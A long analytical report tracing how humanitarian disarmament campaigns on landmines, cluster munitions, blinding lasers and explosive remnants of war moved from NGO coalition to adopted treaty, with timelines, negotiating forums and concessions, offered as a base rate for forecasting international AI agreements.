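# How long humanitarian disarmament campaigns take to produce binding law, and what this implies for AI agreements

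## What counts as a campaign, a start date and binding law

Humanitarian disarmament is the effort to ban or restrict weapons in order to prevent human suffering, rather than to balance military power between states. Since the early 1990s, coalitions of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), working with sympathetic governments, have campaigned on these grounds against landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and several other kinds of arms. Some campaigns won a treaty within five years, some needed about ten, and some have won none after more than twenty. Forecasts of new international agreements, such as one on artificial intelligence, can use these campaigns as a base rate, meaning how often and how fast comparable efforts succeeded.

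How long campaigns take to produce binding law depends on which start and end dates are used and whether failed campaigns are counted. In the 1950s, for example, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, was already singling out landmines for the harm they do. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) dates the founding of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines to October 1992, when six NGOs met in New York. Canada's foreign minister called for a treaty in October 1996, and negotiators agreed the text in September 1997. The ban therefore took about forty years, just under five years or less than one year, depending on which start date is used.

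### Humanitarian disarmament and arms control between rivals

For most of the Cold War, arms control meant agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union that capped the numbers and types of certain weapons. The agreements were meant to keep deterrence stable and make a war between the two less likely. Neither trusted the other, so ways of checking compliance mattered a great deal. *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, Petrova's course unit for the European Union's non-proliferation programme, explains that critics thought little of the results because nuclear stocks kept growing. They peaked at some 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and states had acquired more than half of these after arms control efforts began in the early 1960s.

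Humanitarian disarmament starts from the injuries a weapon causes. Its legal basis is international humanitarian law, the rules for the conduct of war, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause superfluous injury. Governments disagree about which weapons break those rules, so campaigners seek a treaty to settle the question for each weapon. The landmine and cluster munition treaties forbid member states to produce, stockpile, transfer or use these weapons, and oblige them to clear contaminated ground and help victims. Neither treaty has a verification system beyond annual reports by governments. NGOs check compliance and publicly name violators.

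A humanitarian treaty can be quicker to conclude than an agreement meant to stabilise relations between rivals, because it can go ahead without the rivals. States concluded the landmine and cluster munition treaties despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China.

Some treaties are borderline cases. Petrova judges that security and strategic interests drove the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1971 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992, despite any humanitarian concerns, so neither counts as a case here. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, credits the movement with treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and the arms trade, and with one political declaration. It omits the protocols on blinding lasers (1995) and on explosives left behind after war (2003), which states added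 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty of 1980. Both protocols exist because of what the weapons do to people, so they belong in the reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison.

### From campaign to binding law

A weapons treaty usually begins with a campaign, in which NGOs document the harm, form a coalition and settle on a demand. Individual governments then endorse that demand by declaring support for a ban, halting their own exports or passing domestic laws. In March 1995, Belgium became the first country to outlaw anti-personnel mines in its domestic law. Once enough governments agree, some body has to adopt a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to negotiate a treaty.

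A group with a mandate only to discuss a weapon can work for years without producing a draft treaty. In December 2021 most parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) wanted to move towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), the conference instead gave an expert group a mandate to discuss, telling it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

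Negotiations end in adoption, when the negotiating states agree the final text, but adoption does not bind any state. The treaty then opens for signature, and a government that signs announces that it intends to join. Each state ratifies by depositing a formal document with the treaty's custodian, usually after its parliament has approved. The treaty enters into force when ratifications reach a threshold fixed in the text. The *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) requires twenty ratifications plus a wait of six months. States adopted it in October 1980 and could sign it for a year from April 1981, and it took effect in December 1983. The later protocols were only a few months quicker. The protocol on blinding lasers went from adoption in October 1995 to entry into force in July 1998, and the one on explosive remnants of war from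 November 2003 to November 2006. The landmine treaty took about seventeen months from adoption to entry into force.

Even then the treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, although a rule can eventually become customary law, which binds all states. States can also leave. A CCW party may withdraw on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. In 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty, citing national security.

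A political declaration is a commitment that states sign without taking on a legal obligation. It needs no ratification and never enters into force. The main example is the declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which governments endorsed in Dublin in November 2022. Campaigners disagree about the value of such declarations. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots ruled out supporting political declarations, codes of conduct or anything else short of new international law. Human Rights Watch later added that voluntary principles would lend legitimacy to any weapon that complied with them. The Harvard clinic, however, lists the Dublin declaration among the movement's achievements.

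A declaration can also be a step towards binding law. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the Oslo Declaration, which set the goal of a cluster munitions treaty by the end of 2008, and they met the deadline. But a declaration does not itself count as binding law when measuring how long a campaign took, so the campaign on explosive weapons counts as one that has produced none.

### Three routes to a treaty

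The CCW offers the most established route. Its main text contains general provisions on scope, joining and leaving, while its annexed protocols set the rules on particular weapons. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. That is why UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 parties to the convention in July 2023 but only 97 to the protocol on explosive remnants.

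Any party may propose a protocol on another weapon, but the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* notes that every party must agree to add it. A 2005 UN legal opinion defined consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so any one government can block a decision by objecting. Human Rights Watch argues that in practice strong states use this power freely, while weaker ones hold back for fear of alienating allies.

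Before the Second World War, states mostly made treaties on the laws of war by majority decision, Petrova writes, and some great powers did not join. In the 1970s, Sweden and other neutral and non-aligned states tried to write bans on a range of conventional weapons into new protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The major powers blocked the bans, and separate negotiations produced the CCW, which combined humanitarian rules with the decision-making practices of Cold War arms control.

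A stand-alone process avoids the consensus rule by moving the talks out of the forum that imposes it. A sponsor government invites other willing states to a series of conferences and stakes its diplomatic reputation on meeting a deadline. Canada did this for landmines in 1996 and Norway for cluster munitions from late 2006, in each case after a CCW conference had disappointed them. In both processes, only governments that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a treaty could take full part in the final conference. In the landmine talks, the others could attend only as observers. The rules allowed decisions on substance by a two-thirds majority, but neither conference needed to vote.

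The remaining route is the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote and none has a veto. A majority can pass a resolution that convenes a negotiating conference. In 2016, 123 states voted to open talks on a nuclear weapons ban, and in July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty under a two-thirds rule, with one vote against and one abstention. Under a consensus rule, the Netherlands, which cast the vote against, could have blocked it. An Assembly vote in 2009 also started the negotiations on the arms trade.

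Human Rights Watch attributes the success of the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear talks to a common purpose, voting, clear deadlines and broad participation, and reports that they took seven to fifteen months from initiation to adoption. These conclusions need some discounting because the organisation was urging governments to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW. It also compared only processes that had ended in a treaty, so the comparison cannot show how often such processes fail. The nuclear talks moved quickly partly because no nuclear-armed state joined them, which Human Rights Watch says removed the opposition to ambitious provisions.

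### Where the clock starts and stops

The start date could be when the first proposal is made, when the coalition forms, when a government first becomes a sponsor, or when states adopt a negotiating mandate.

First proposals are hard to date and may come long before a campaign, because people suggest many ideas that nobody acts on. Handicap International, a French NGO, proposed banning cluster munitions in 1998, when Human Rights Watch and others in the field still opposed a ban. The Cluster Munition Coalition formed five years later.

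Sponsorship and mandates are easier to date, but only campaigns that are already going well reach them. Measured from the mandate, the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear treaties each appear to have taken about a year, and campaigns still searching for a sponsor are left out of the sample. A forecast for a new campaign based on that figure would be far too optimistic.

For these reasons, the durations in the following sections run from the public founding of the coalition, or from the first formal proposal where no coalition existed. Successful and failed campaigns both have such a date, though choosing it still takes some judgement. According to the timeline in *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman, 2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in New York in 2012 and launched publicly in London in 2013, so its duration runs from 2013. On small arms, NGOs founded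 a first network in 1998, and Amnesty International and Oxfam created a second coalition, Control Arms, in 2003. The duration for the Arms Trade Treaty runs from 2003 because the founders of Control Arms set it up to win that treaty. Starting with the earlier network would add five years.

This report measures each campaign up to the date its treaty was adopted. Obligations begin later, at entry into force, but that date depends on how quickly national parliaments act and on a ratification threshold that differs between treaties.

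The end date for each campaign is when states adopt a treaty containing the kind of rule the campaign asked for. For landmines, that is September 1997. The CCW parties had tightened their protocol on mines in May 1996, three and a half years after the landmine coalition formed. That protocol was binding law, but it only regulated most anti-personnel mines, while the campaign wanted all of them banned.

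### Which campaigns count, and why they began when they did

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen name eight targets of international campaigns since 1992: landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, blinding lasers, depleted uranium, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas and autonomous weapons. This report uses their list and adds explosive remnants of war, because that issue also ended in a CCW protocol. They set out to explain how coalitions form rather than which ones succeed, so they did not limit the list to successful campaigns. The list is incomplete, since Docherty and her co-authors also record a project on toxic remnants of war (the pollution that conflict leaves behind), which began in 2012. Any list of this kind probably understates the failures, because campaigns that fade early leave few traces.

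Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen studied six of the campaigns by mapping the links between member organisations' websites, interviewing campaigners and tracing individual careers. They found that launches depended less on whether a war or major policy debate had put an issue in front of governments, as many scholars had assumed, than on when an earlier campaign wound down and released staff and money, and on competition among NGOs to be first to define an issue. The small arms network, for example, began the year after governments signed the landmine treaty, and four years after the Rwandan genocide had shown what small arms could do. The cluster munition coalition began with the landmine campaign's steering committee plus one more organisation. In 2011 two veterans of the cluster munition campaign, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, founded an NGO called Article 36 and used it to build the network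 on explosive weapons.

The evidence fits some cases better than others. The nuclear campaign launched in April 2007, when the talks on cluster munitions had only just begun. Its restructuring in 2012 did follow the end of the cluster munition campaign, as experienced campaigners moved across. The killer robots coalition launched while two other campaigns were competing for the same funds, which suggests rivalry among NGOs more than spare capacity. Even so, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found no event that could have triggered that launch, and no government ready to sponsor it.

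The political scientist Charli Carpenter offers a rival account in a 2011 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*. She argues that the most important factor is which organisations take up an issue, and that a few powerful ones, chiefly Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, act as gatekeepers. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen reply that these two often joined late, after others had got a campaign moving. They disagree with Carpenter about which advocates decide, and on either view the launch date is little evidence of whether governments are ready to negotiate.

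Coalitions tend to form when NGOs have the people or the motive, whether or not governments are ready, so the time from founding to treaty includes the wait for political conditions to become favourable. This mostly makes it more useful as a base rate, because a measure of only the last stretch would not help forecast an issue on which governments were not ready. For example, the war in Lebanon that drew attention to cluster munitions came in 2006, three years into that campaign. Some campaigns are still waiting for favourable conditions.

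However, the cases are not independent. The same NGOs, and often the same individuals, ran successive campaigns with similar humanitarian arguments, so the record is less informative than the number of cases suggests. The later campaigns may also differ from the earlier ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen call some launches "premature", and campaigners told them that running three campaigns in parallel had stretched money and attention thin. Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh (2024), in *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?*, report growing concern that this kind of campaigning is losing momentum. If it is, the average time to binding law since 1992 will underestimate how long a campaign starting now would take.

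## Landmines and cluster munitions: treaties made outside the consensus forum

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each won a comprehensive ban less than five years after their coalitions formed. Both began in the CCW and moved to separate talks when CCW members could not agree. Those talks finished within about eighteen months.

### The landmine ban, 1992 to 1999

NGOs came to the landmine problem through relief work, as their staff treated amputees and cleared fields while wars wound down in Cambodia, Angola, Mozambique and elsewhere. A simple mine could cost as little as three dollars, Petrova notes, while clearance was slow and expensive. The six NGOs that founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992 concluded that only a ban would deal with the cause.

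Governments moved more slowly. Rutherford (2000) notes in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* that all states still regarded landmines as legal weapons in 1994. The United States had suspended its exports of anti-personnel mines in October 1992, but support for a full ban grew only after the ICRC's president called for one in February 1994. Belgium outlawed the weapon in March 1995, Norway's parliament told its government in June to work for a ban, and Switzerland and Canada declared their support that November.

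By then the CCW parties were reviewing their protocol on mines. NGOs had persuaded France to ask for the review, which opened in autumn 1995 and ended on 3 May 1996. The parties banned mines that detectors cannot find and tightened the rules on self-neutralising mechanisms, recording minefields and clearing them. More than 40 states already wanted to prohibit anti-personnel mines altogether, but the consensus rule prevented it. Maslen and Herby (1998), who later sat on the ICRC's delegation to the final negotiations, recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that many people thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement possible at the time. The review did help the campaign by giving NGOs two years of access to the diplomats they needed to win over.

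As the review closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states later in the year. Fifty states took full part in the meeting, held in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and 24 more came as observers. In the closing session Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the governments there by inviting all states to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and the campaign backed the invitation immediately, but only about 50 governments had publicly supported a ban, and Maslen and Herby write that success was far from certain.

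Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly urged states to conclude a ban as soon as possible, with more than 150 votes in favour, ten abstentions and none against. Four negotiating meetings followed in 1997:

- **Vienna, 12 to 14 February.** Representatives of 111 governments discussed the Austrian draft and disagreed about verification.
- **Bonn, 24 and 25 April.** Germany hosted a meeting on verification alone. It drew 121 countries and did not settle the question.
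- **Brussels, 24 to 27 June.** Maslen and Herby put attendance at 156 states, while the treaty's own history, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, gives 154. Of these, 97 signed a declaration that sent the Austrian draft forward for final negotiation.
- **Oslo, 1 to 18 September.** Some ninety states took full part and thirty attended as observers, according to a note to the reprinted text of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (1997).

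More than a third of the states present in Brussels did not sign, so attendance overstated support. Regional meetings ran alongside these four and brought in governments from countries with mines in the ground. At one in Johannesburg in May, 25 African governments committed to signing the treaty.

Diana, Princess of Wales, visited a minefield and mine victims in Angola in January 1997 and called for a total ban. She died on 31 August, the day before the Oslo conference opened. Maslen and Herby list the press coverage after her death among the reasons for the conference's success, along with political will and the skill of its South African chairman, Jacob Selebi. But the publicity did not start the process or create its majority, since the Angola visit came three months after Axworthy's invitation and 97 governments had already signed the Brussels Declaration by the time she died.

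The conference agreed the text on 17 September and formally adopted it the next day, before its scheduled three weeks had ended. In December, 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. It needed forty ratifications and then a further six months to enter into force, which it did on 1 March 1999. Rutherford calls it the quickest major international agreement ever to enter into force.

### The cluster munition ban, 2003 to 2010

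A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive submunitions, often over an area the size of a football field. Roughly 5 to 40 per cent of them fail to explode and lie on the ground like landmines. Governments discussed the weapon in the 1970s, but American and British experts disputed that its effects were indiscriminate, and the subject dropped off the agenda. In the early 1990s NGOs chose to concentrate on landmines.

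Cluster munitions drew attention again when NATO used them in Kosovo in 1999, and Human Rights Watch called on states that year to stop using them. The United States then used them in Afghanistan, and both the United States and Britain used them in Iraq. In November 2003 the CCW parties adopted a protocol on clearing explosive remnants of war, but it did not restrict the use of cluster munitions. NGOs founded the Cluster Munition Coalition the same month.

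For the next three years the CCW parties discussed whether existing law covered cluster munitions. The United States and others rejected any negotiation on them in the CCW from 2000 until 2007, according to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*. The campaign made its first gains in individual countries in the first half of 2006, when Belgium banned the weapon and Norway suspended its use.

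During the war in Lebanon in July and August 2006, Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon on a large scale, and Hezbollah reportedly fired some into Israel. The Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* estimates that perhaps a million of the submunitions fired into Lebanon failed to explode. Three months after the war, at a CCW review conference, a group of states proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2006) named 30 countries in favour and eight that rejected the proposal: Australia, China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain offered further discussions on explosive remnants, with a focus on cluster munitions. Reaching Critical Will reported that the United States called this the only proposal it "could live with". The parties settled for talks of that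 kind.

On 17 November 2006, the last day of the review, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his country would hold its own conference. Forty-nine states came to Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 46 of them endorsed a declaration promising a treaty by the end of 2008. Japan, Poland and Romania declined because they preferred to work through the CCW. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed away.

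France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom surprised many of those present by endorsing the declaration. Two of its features, reported in the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Treaty Effort Moving Ahead*, made this easier for doubtful governments. It aimed only at cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and it postponed deciding which ones did. Several signatories, including Germany, Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands, also treated 2008 as an ambition rather than a firm deadline.

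Participation then grew quickly (Borrie 2008, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*). Sixty-eight states attended the Lima meeting in May 2007, 138 went to Vienna that December, and 124 went to Wellington in February 2008. Most states at the first Oslo meeting were Western and developed, but many of the newcomers were developing countries, some with unexploded submunitions on their land. These countries cared more about the weapon's effects than about its military uses. In Dublin, 107 states took full part and 20 observed. They agreed the text on 28 May 2008 and adopted it on 30 May. The treaty opened for signature in Oslo that December and entered into force on 1 August 2010, after thirty ratifications and a six-month wait.

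### How the method worked

Norway and its partners copied Canada's method closely. A small core group of governments ran each process. Austria, Belgium, Canada, Norway, Mexico and South Africa were among the leaders on landmines. The cluster munitions group consisted of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Other states could join at any stage, but only if they accepted the goal.

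To vote at the final conference on each weapon, a state had to endorse a declaration to negotiate, which was the Brussels Declaration for landmines and the Wellington Declaration for cluster munitions. By the end of the first week of the Dublin conference, 119 states had endorsed the Wellington Declaration. Governments opposed to any ban therefore had no vote, while those that wanted a weaker ban took part and had made a public commitment that made it awkward to walk out.

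The core group also controlled the draft. In the CCW, negotiators recorded every disagreement in the text in square brackets. In January 2008 CCW experts produced a one-page definition of cluster munitions with 40 brackets and more than 50 possible readings. In the Oslo Process the chair listened to proposals and rewrote the text according to the balance of opinion. At Wellington a group made up mostly of US allies, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed hard to get their amendments into the draft. The chairman, Don MacKay of New Zealand, refused to negotiate the text there and put their proposals into a separate compendium.

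The group objected because the status of the draft could matter if the Dublin conference had to vote. The rules in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008) made the core group's draft the basic proposal. Delegates had to seek general agreement first, and if they failed, the president could recommend a vote under the two-thirds rule. In the plenary, a state that wanted to change the draft would have had to win over two thirds of the conference, whereas in the CCW it could have withheld its consent. Neither final conference voted, but delegates knew a vote was possible. On Dublin's opening day the president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, told delegates that he hoped for consensus but that they would adopt a treaty by the end of the following week in any case.

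NGOs attended the talks throughout as observers, and the core group relied on their expertise. Some governments wanted to exempt submunitions designed to destroy themselves if they fail to explode, because manufacturers put the failure rate of such models at one or two per cent. For the Vienna meeting in December 2007, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Norwegian People's Aid and a British bomb disposal expert used field evidence from the Lebanon war to examine one of these models, the M85, which Israel had used there. They found that close to 10 per cent had failed, which badly damaged the case for the exemption.

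American officials thought the NGOs had too much influence. Richard Kidd of the State Department complained that the organisers let NGOs heckle government delegations. But a Swiss ambassador negotiated one subject, joint military operations with states outside the treaty, in closed meetings with fewer than twenty delegations.

### Most of the time passed before a sponsor acted

The dates of the two campaigns divide each one into a long wait and a short negotiation.

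| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition founded | October 1992 | November 2003 |
| Sponsor announces its process | October 1996 | November 2006 |
| Treaty adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 |
| Treaty in force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Founding to sponsor's announcement | 48 months | 36 months |
| Announcement to adoption | 11 months | 18 months |
| Founding to adoption | 59 months | 54 months |
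| Adoption to entry into force | 17 months | 26 months |

The landmine campaign waited for a sponsor for about four fifths of its length, and the cluster munition campaign for about two thirds. Other reasonable choices of date change these shares only a little. If Canada is counted as the sponsor from May 1996, when it announced the Ottawa meeting, the landmine campaign still waited for 43 of its 59 months. Petrova dates Norway's first pledge to lead an effort on cluster munitions to October 2006, which shortens the wait in that campaign by a month.

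Rutherford's figure of "about fourteen months" for the landmine negotiations runs from Axworthy's invitation to the signing ceremony, so it leaves out the four-year wait before the invitation.

The campaigns needed much of that time to build support among governments. Axworthy could count on about 50 in October 1996, and Norway on about 30 when it acted ten years later. The timing also followed the CCW's calendar, with Canada and Norway each calling a meeting on the last day of a review conference. Public failure in the consensus forum gave each sponsor a justification for leaving it and a list of states that had just been unable to get what they wanted there. Review conferences came only about every five years, so the wait probably depended partly on how soon the next one came after a coalition was founded.

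With two cases, it is hard to say how much of the speed came from the method. The best available comparison is the CCW, whose parties negotiated on cluster munitions from 2007 to 2011 without result, while the Oslo Process took fifteen months from its first conference to a treaty. Of the CCW's 105 parties, 68 took part in the Oslo Process's final negotiations in Dublin. However, the two processes differed in both their voting rules and who took part, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

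### What the negotiators gave up

On landmines, the negotiators mostly gave up powerful members to keep the ban simple. The United States proposed an exception for Korea, where mines guard the border with the North, and another for anti-personnel mines packaged with other weapons. The Irish Times' *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval* reported that Washington had sought a nine-year grace period for Korea. The conference refused both exceptions. African states, about a third of the full participants, insisted on an immediate and unambiguous ban, according to the Acronym Institute. When the press took an interest in Washington's position, Selebi told reporters, "The world is bigger than that." President Clinton said the treaty would expose American forces to unacceptable risks. RFE/RL (1997) noted that Russia, China and India had not attended.

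Negotiators also gave up strict verification. Some governments wanted inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, while others argued that a humanitarian treaty did not need them and that inspections might deter states from joining. The ICRC advised negotiators not to let the question hold up the ban. They settled on detailed reports from each member, with a procedure for sending a fact-finding mission when other members doubted a state's compliance. Negotiators also extended the deadline for destroying stockpiles from one year in the first draft to four, and allowed heavily mined countries to renew the ten-year deadline for clearance. The conference did not accept a Swiss proposal to oblige members to prosecute any of their nationals who used mines. Anti-vehicle mines stayed legal, including those fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them.

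In Dublin, by contrast, the negotiators accepted weaker terms to keep American allies in the treaty. The allies feared that their soldiers could face prosecution if they fought alongside American forces that used cluster munitions. Stephen Mull of the State Department encouraged this fear during the conference, telling journalists that the draft would stop American warships from helping after natural disasters because most of those ships carried cluster munitions. Article 21 of the treaty allows members to take part in joint operations with states that still use cluster munitions, provided they do not request them when the choice of weapon is theirs alone. The Cluster Munition Coalition criticised the article sharply.

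The negotiators' other large concession was to exclude from the definition of cluster munitions any weapon with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, finds and attacks a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. At least one existing weapon, a German artillery shell, met these conditions.

In return the allies gave up almost all their cluster munitions. The British government went to Dublin hoping to keep some of its own. During the conference several retired generals wrote to *The Times* urging it to give them all up, and on 28 May Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed to a ban that covered the weapons then in British service. The treaty has no transition period. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Dublin Conference Update* (2008) called the text "a stunning success" and stressed that it covered every cluster munition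 anyone had used. The coalition was writing for its own supporters, but the British reversal supports that assessment.

### The missing producers and the rival protocol

Critics said that both treaties left out the states that mattered most. The charge was stronger against the cluster munition treaty. Bent Wigotski, a Danish ambassador who took part in the Dublin negotiations, told the Arms Control Association that countries with more than 90 per cent of the world's stockpiles had no intention of joining. He thought the comparison with landmines was misleading, because cluster munitions made up a much larger part of those countries' firepower. Mull argued that the treaty could not solve the humanitarian problem unless the main producers and users agreed on how to regulate the weapons. Supporters replied that the landmine treaty had changed the behaviour of states that had not joined it. By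 2008 trade in anti-personnel mines had almost stopped, and most of the big producers outside the treaty had generally stopped laying new ones.

The critics wanted to use the CCW instead, and they had the chance to try it. In June 2007 the United States came out in favour of CCW talks on cluster munitions, which it had helped to block months earlier. The Arms Control Association reported that the US delegation attributed the change to the importance of the issue and the concerns of other countries. Borrie mentions another reading, that Washington wanted to keep its allies from committing to the Oslo Process. In November 2007 the CCW parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal" that would balance military and humanitarian considerations. Borrie doubts that they would have agreed even to this without pressure from the Oslo Process. Russia doubted at the time that there was any practical basis for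 negotiation.

Little happened until 2010, when a new chairman took over. The draft he and his colleagues brought to the November 2011 review conference would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted later ones, while letting members delay the safety requirements for twelve years. Most of the major producers, including China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea, gave it at least tacit support, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*. The United States backed it strongly and said the 1980 rule alone would remove more than two million weapons from its stockpile.

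The opposition came mainly from states that had joined the 2008 treaty. They objected that the protocol would permit newer weapons that the treaty already banned. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director of arms control, said the treaty's members were being asked to approve the continued use of cluster munitions. A diplomat from one member state doubted anyone still intended to use weapons from before 1980. Austria, Mexico and Norway had proposed their own draft in July, which did not define cluster munitions, but the conference never seriously debated it. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC also opposed the main draft. A few members of the 2008 treaty, including Germany and Australia, were willing to work with the text. On the last day, 25 November 2011, more than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties said there was no consensus, and the protocol failed. Human Rights Watch welcomed the result in *Cluster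 Bombs* (2011) as the defeat of an attempt to weaken the ban.

The failure weakens both sides of the argument. The main producers had four years to write rules in the CCW with everyone present, and produced only a text that more than 50 governments considered worse than none. But the states behind the 2008 treaty used the consensus rule to block that text, so the record does not show that producers would have refused every legal limit. The text might have failed even if the treaty's supporters had not blocked it, because Pakistan objected to the 1980 date as discriminatory and India had reservations.

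Forecasters can use the 54 months of the cluster munition campaign to estimate how soon willing states can agree on a ban. If the agreement has to include the main producers, the four years of CCW talks are the closer precedent, and they produced no law. Afterwards the United States said it would continue with its own voluntary policy, and the countries that held most of the world's cluster munitions were bound by neither the ban nor the weaker protocol.

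## Blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war: protocols agreed by consensus

The CCW has sometimes produced binding law that the United States, Russia and China all supported. Since 1980 its parties have added two such protocols, on blinding lasers (1995) and explosive remnants of war (2003). The laser protocol took nine years from the proposal that started the effort, and the one on remnants took about three. Neither required a major military power to give up a weapon it relied on.

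### How blinding lasers reached the CCW

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. The same kind of beam can burn the retina, and by the 1980s several countries were developing lasers to use against sensors or eyes. According to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, but few other governments took an interest.

In October 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution at the International Conference of the Red Cross treating the use of lasers to blind soldiers as illegal. The conference brings together governments, the ICRC and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states with an interest in such weapons opposed the wording, and that most of the others thought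 the weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

Sweden raised the subject at the UN General Assembly in November 1986 and November 1987, and proposed a ban again at UN meetings in 1988, without success. In September 1988 the US Army's chief lawyer cited these failures in a memorandum, reprinted as the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), arguing that nobody would need a new rule if blinding soldiers with lasers were already illegal. He also argued that lasers were more humane than bullets and shell fragments, which also blind people and are more likely to kill them. He thought a ban would be inconsistent because it would protect a soldier walking ten metres from a tank, while soldiers riding on the tank could lawfully be blinded by a laser aimed at it.

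The ICRC held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991 to test such claims. They covered the technology, the medical effects, the psychological effects of sudden blindness and the law. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. The participants disagreed about whether existing law banned blinding, but the great majority wanted a specific rule and suggested a CCW protocol.

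The CCW did not provide for automatic reviews, so there was no conference at which to propose a protocol on blinding lasers. France asked for a review in February 1993 because of landmines, and Sweden had to press hard for the preparatory documents to leave room for other subjects. The experts preparing the review discussed lasers in August 1994, when twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke, including Russia, favoured a ban on using lasers to blind. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and the chairman had a draft. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the problems it would create for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

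### The American reversal

The ICRC had by then taken its case to the public. In September 1994 it published a brochure with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover, and the World Medical Association and groups representing blind people and veterans joined its call. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser weapon programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. It found that the programmes were little known even within the US military and that the Secretary of Defense's office did not appear to have an overview of them.

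One of the ten, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), was close to production. It was mounted on an M-16 rifle, and the Army said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. That spring the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a laser at an arms fair in the Philippines, and its sales leaflet advertised the weapon's ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Doswald-Beck thinks these two weapons helped the campaign, because many ministries had assumed that such lasers were a long way off, if they ever came.

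Pressure was also growing in Washington. After the Pentagon sent experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, the commander there, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to use them to dazzle people. Three members of Congress, led by Senator Patrick Leahy, urged the administration to support a ban. President Clinton replied in February that addressing lasers would distract from efforts on landmines. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry.

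On 1 September Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) noted that the Army had awarded a contract for LCMS prototypes the day before. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS in October, while the CCW review conference was meeting in Vienna.

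China's position was unclear when the conference opened on 25 September, but the next day its delegate said China was ready to negotiate. The committee chairman, Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, set aside only four half-day sessions for lasers. The parties adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, although their talks on landmines, the main business of the conference, had broken down. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. The UN's treaty record, *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, lists 111 parties, including China since 1998, Russia since 1999 and the United States since 2009.

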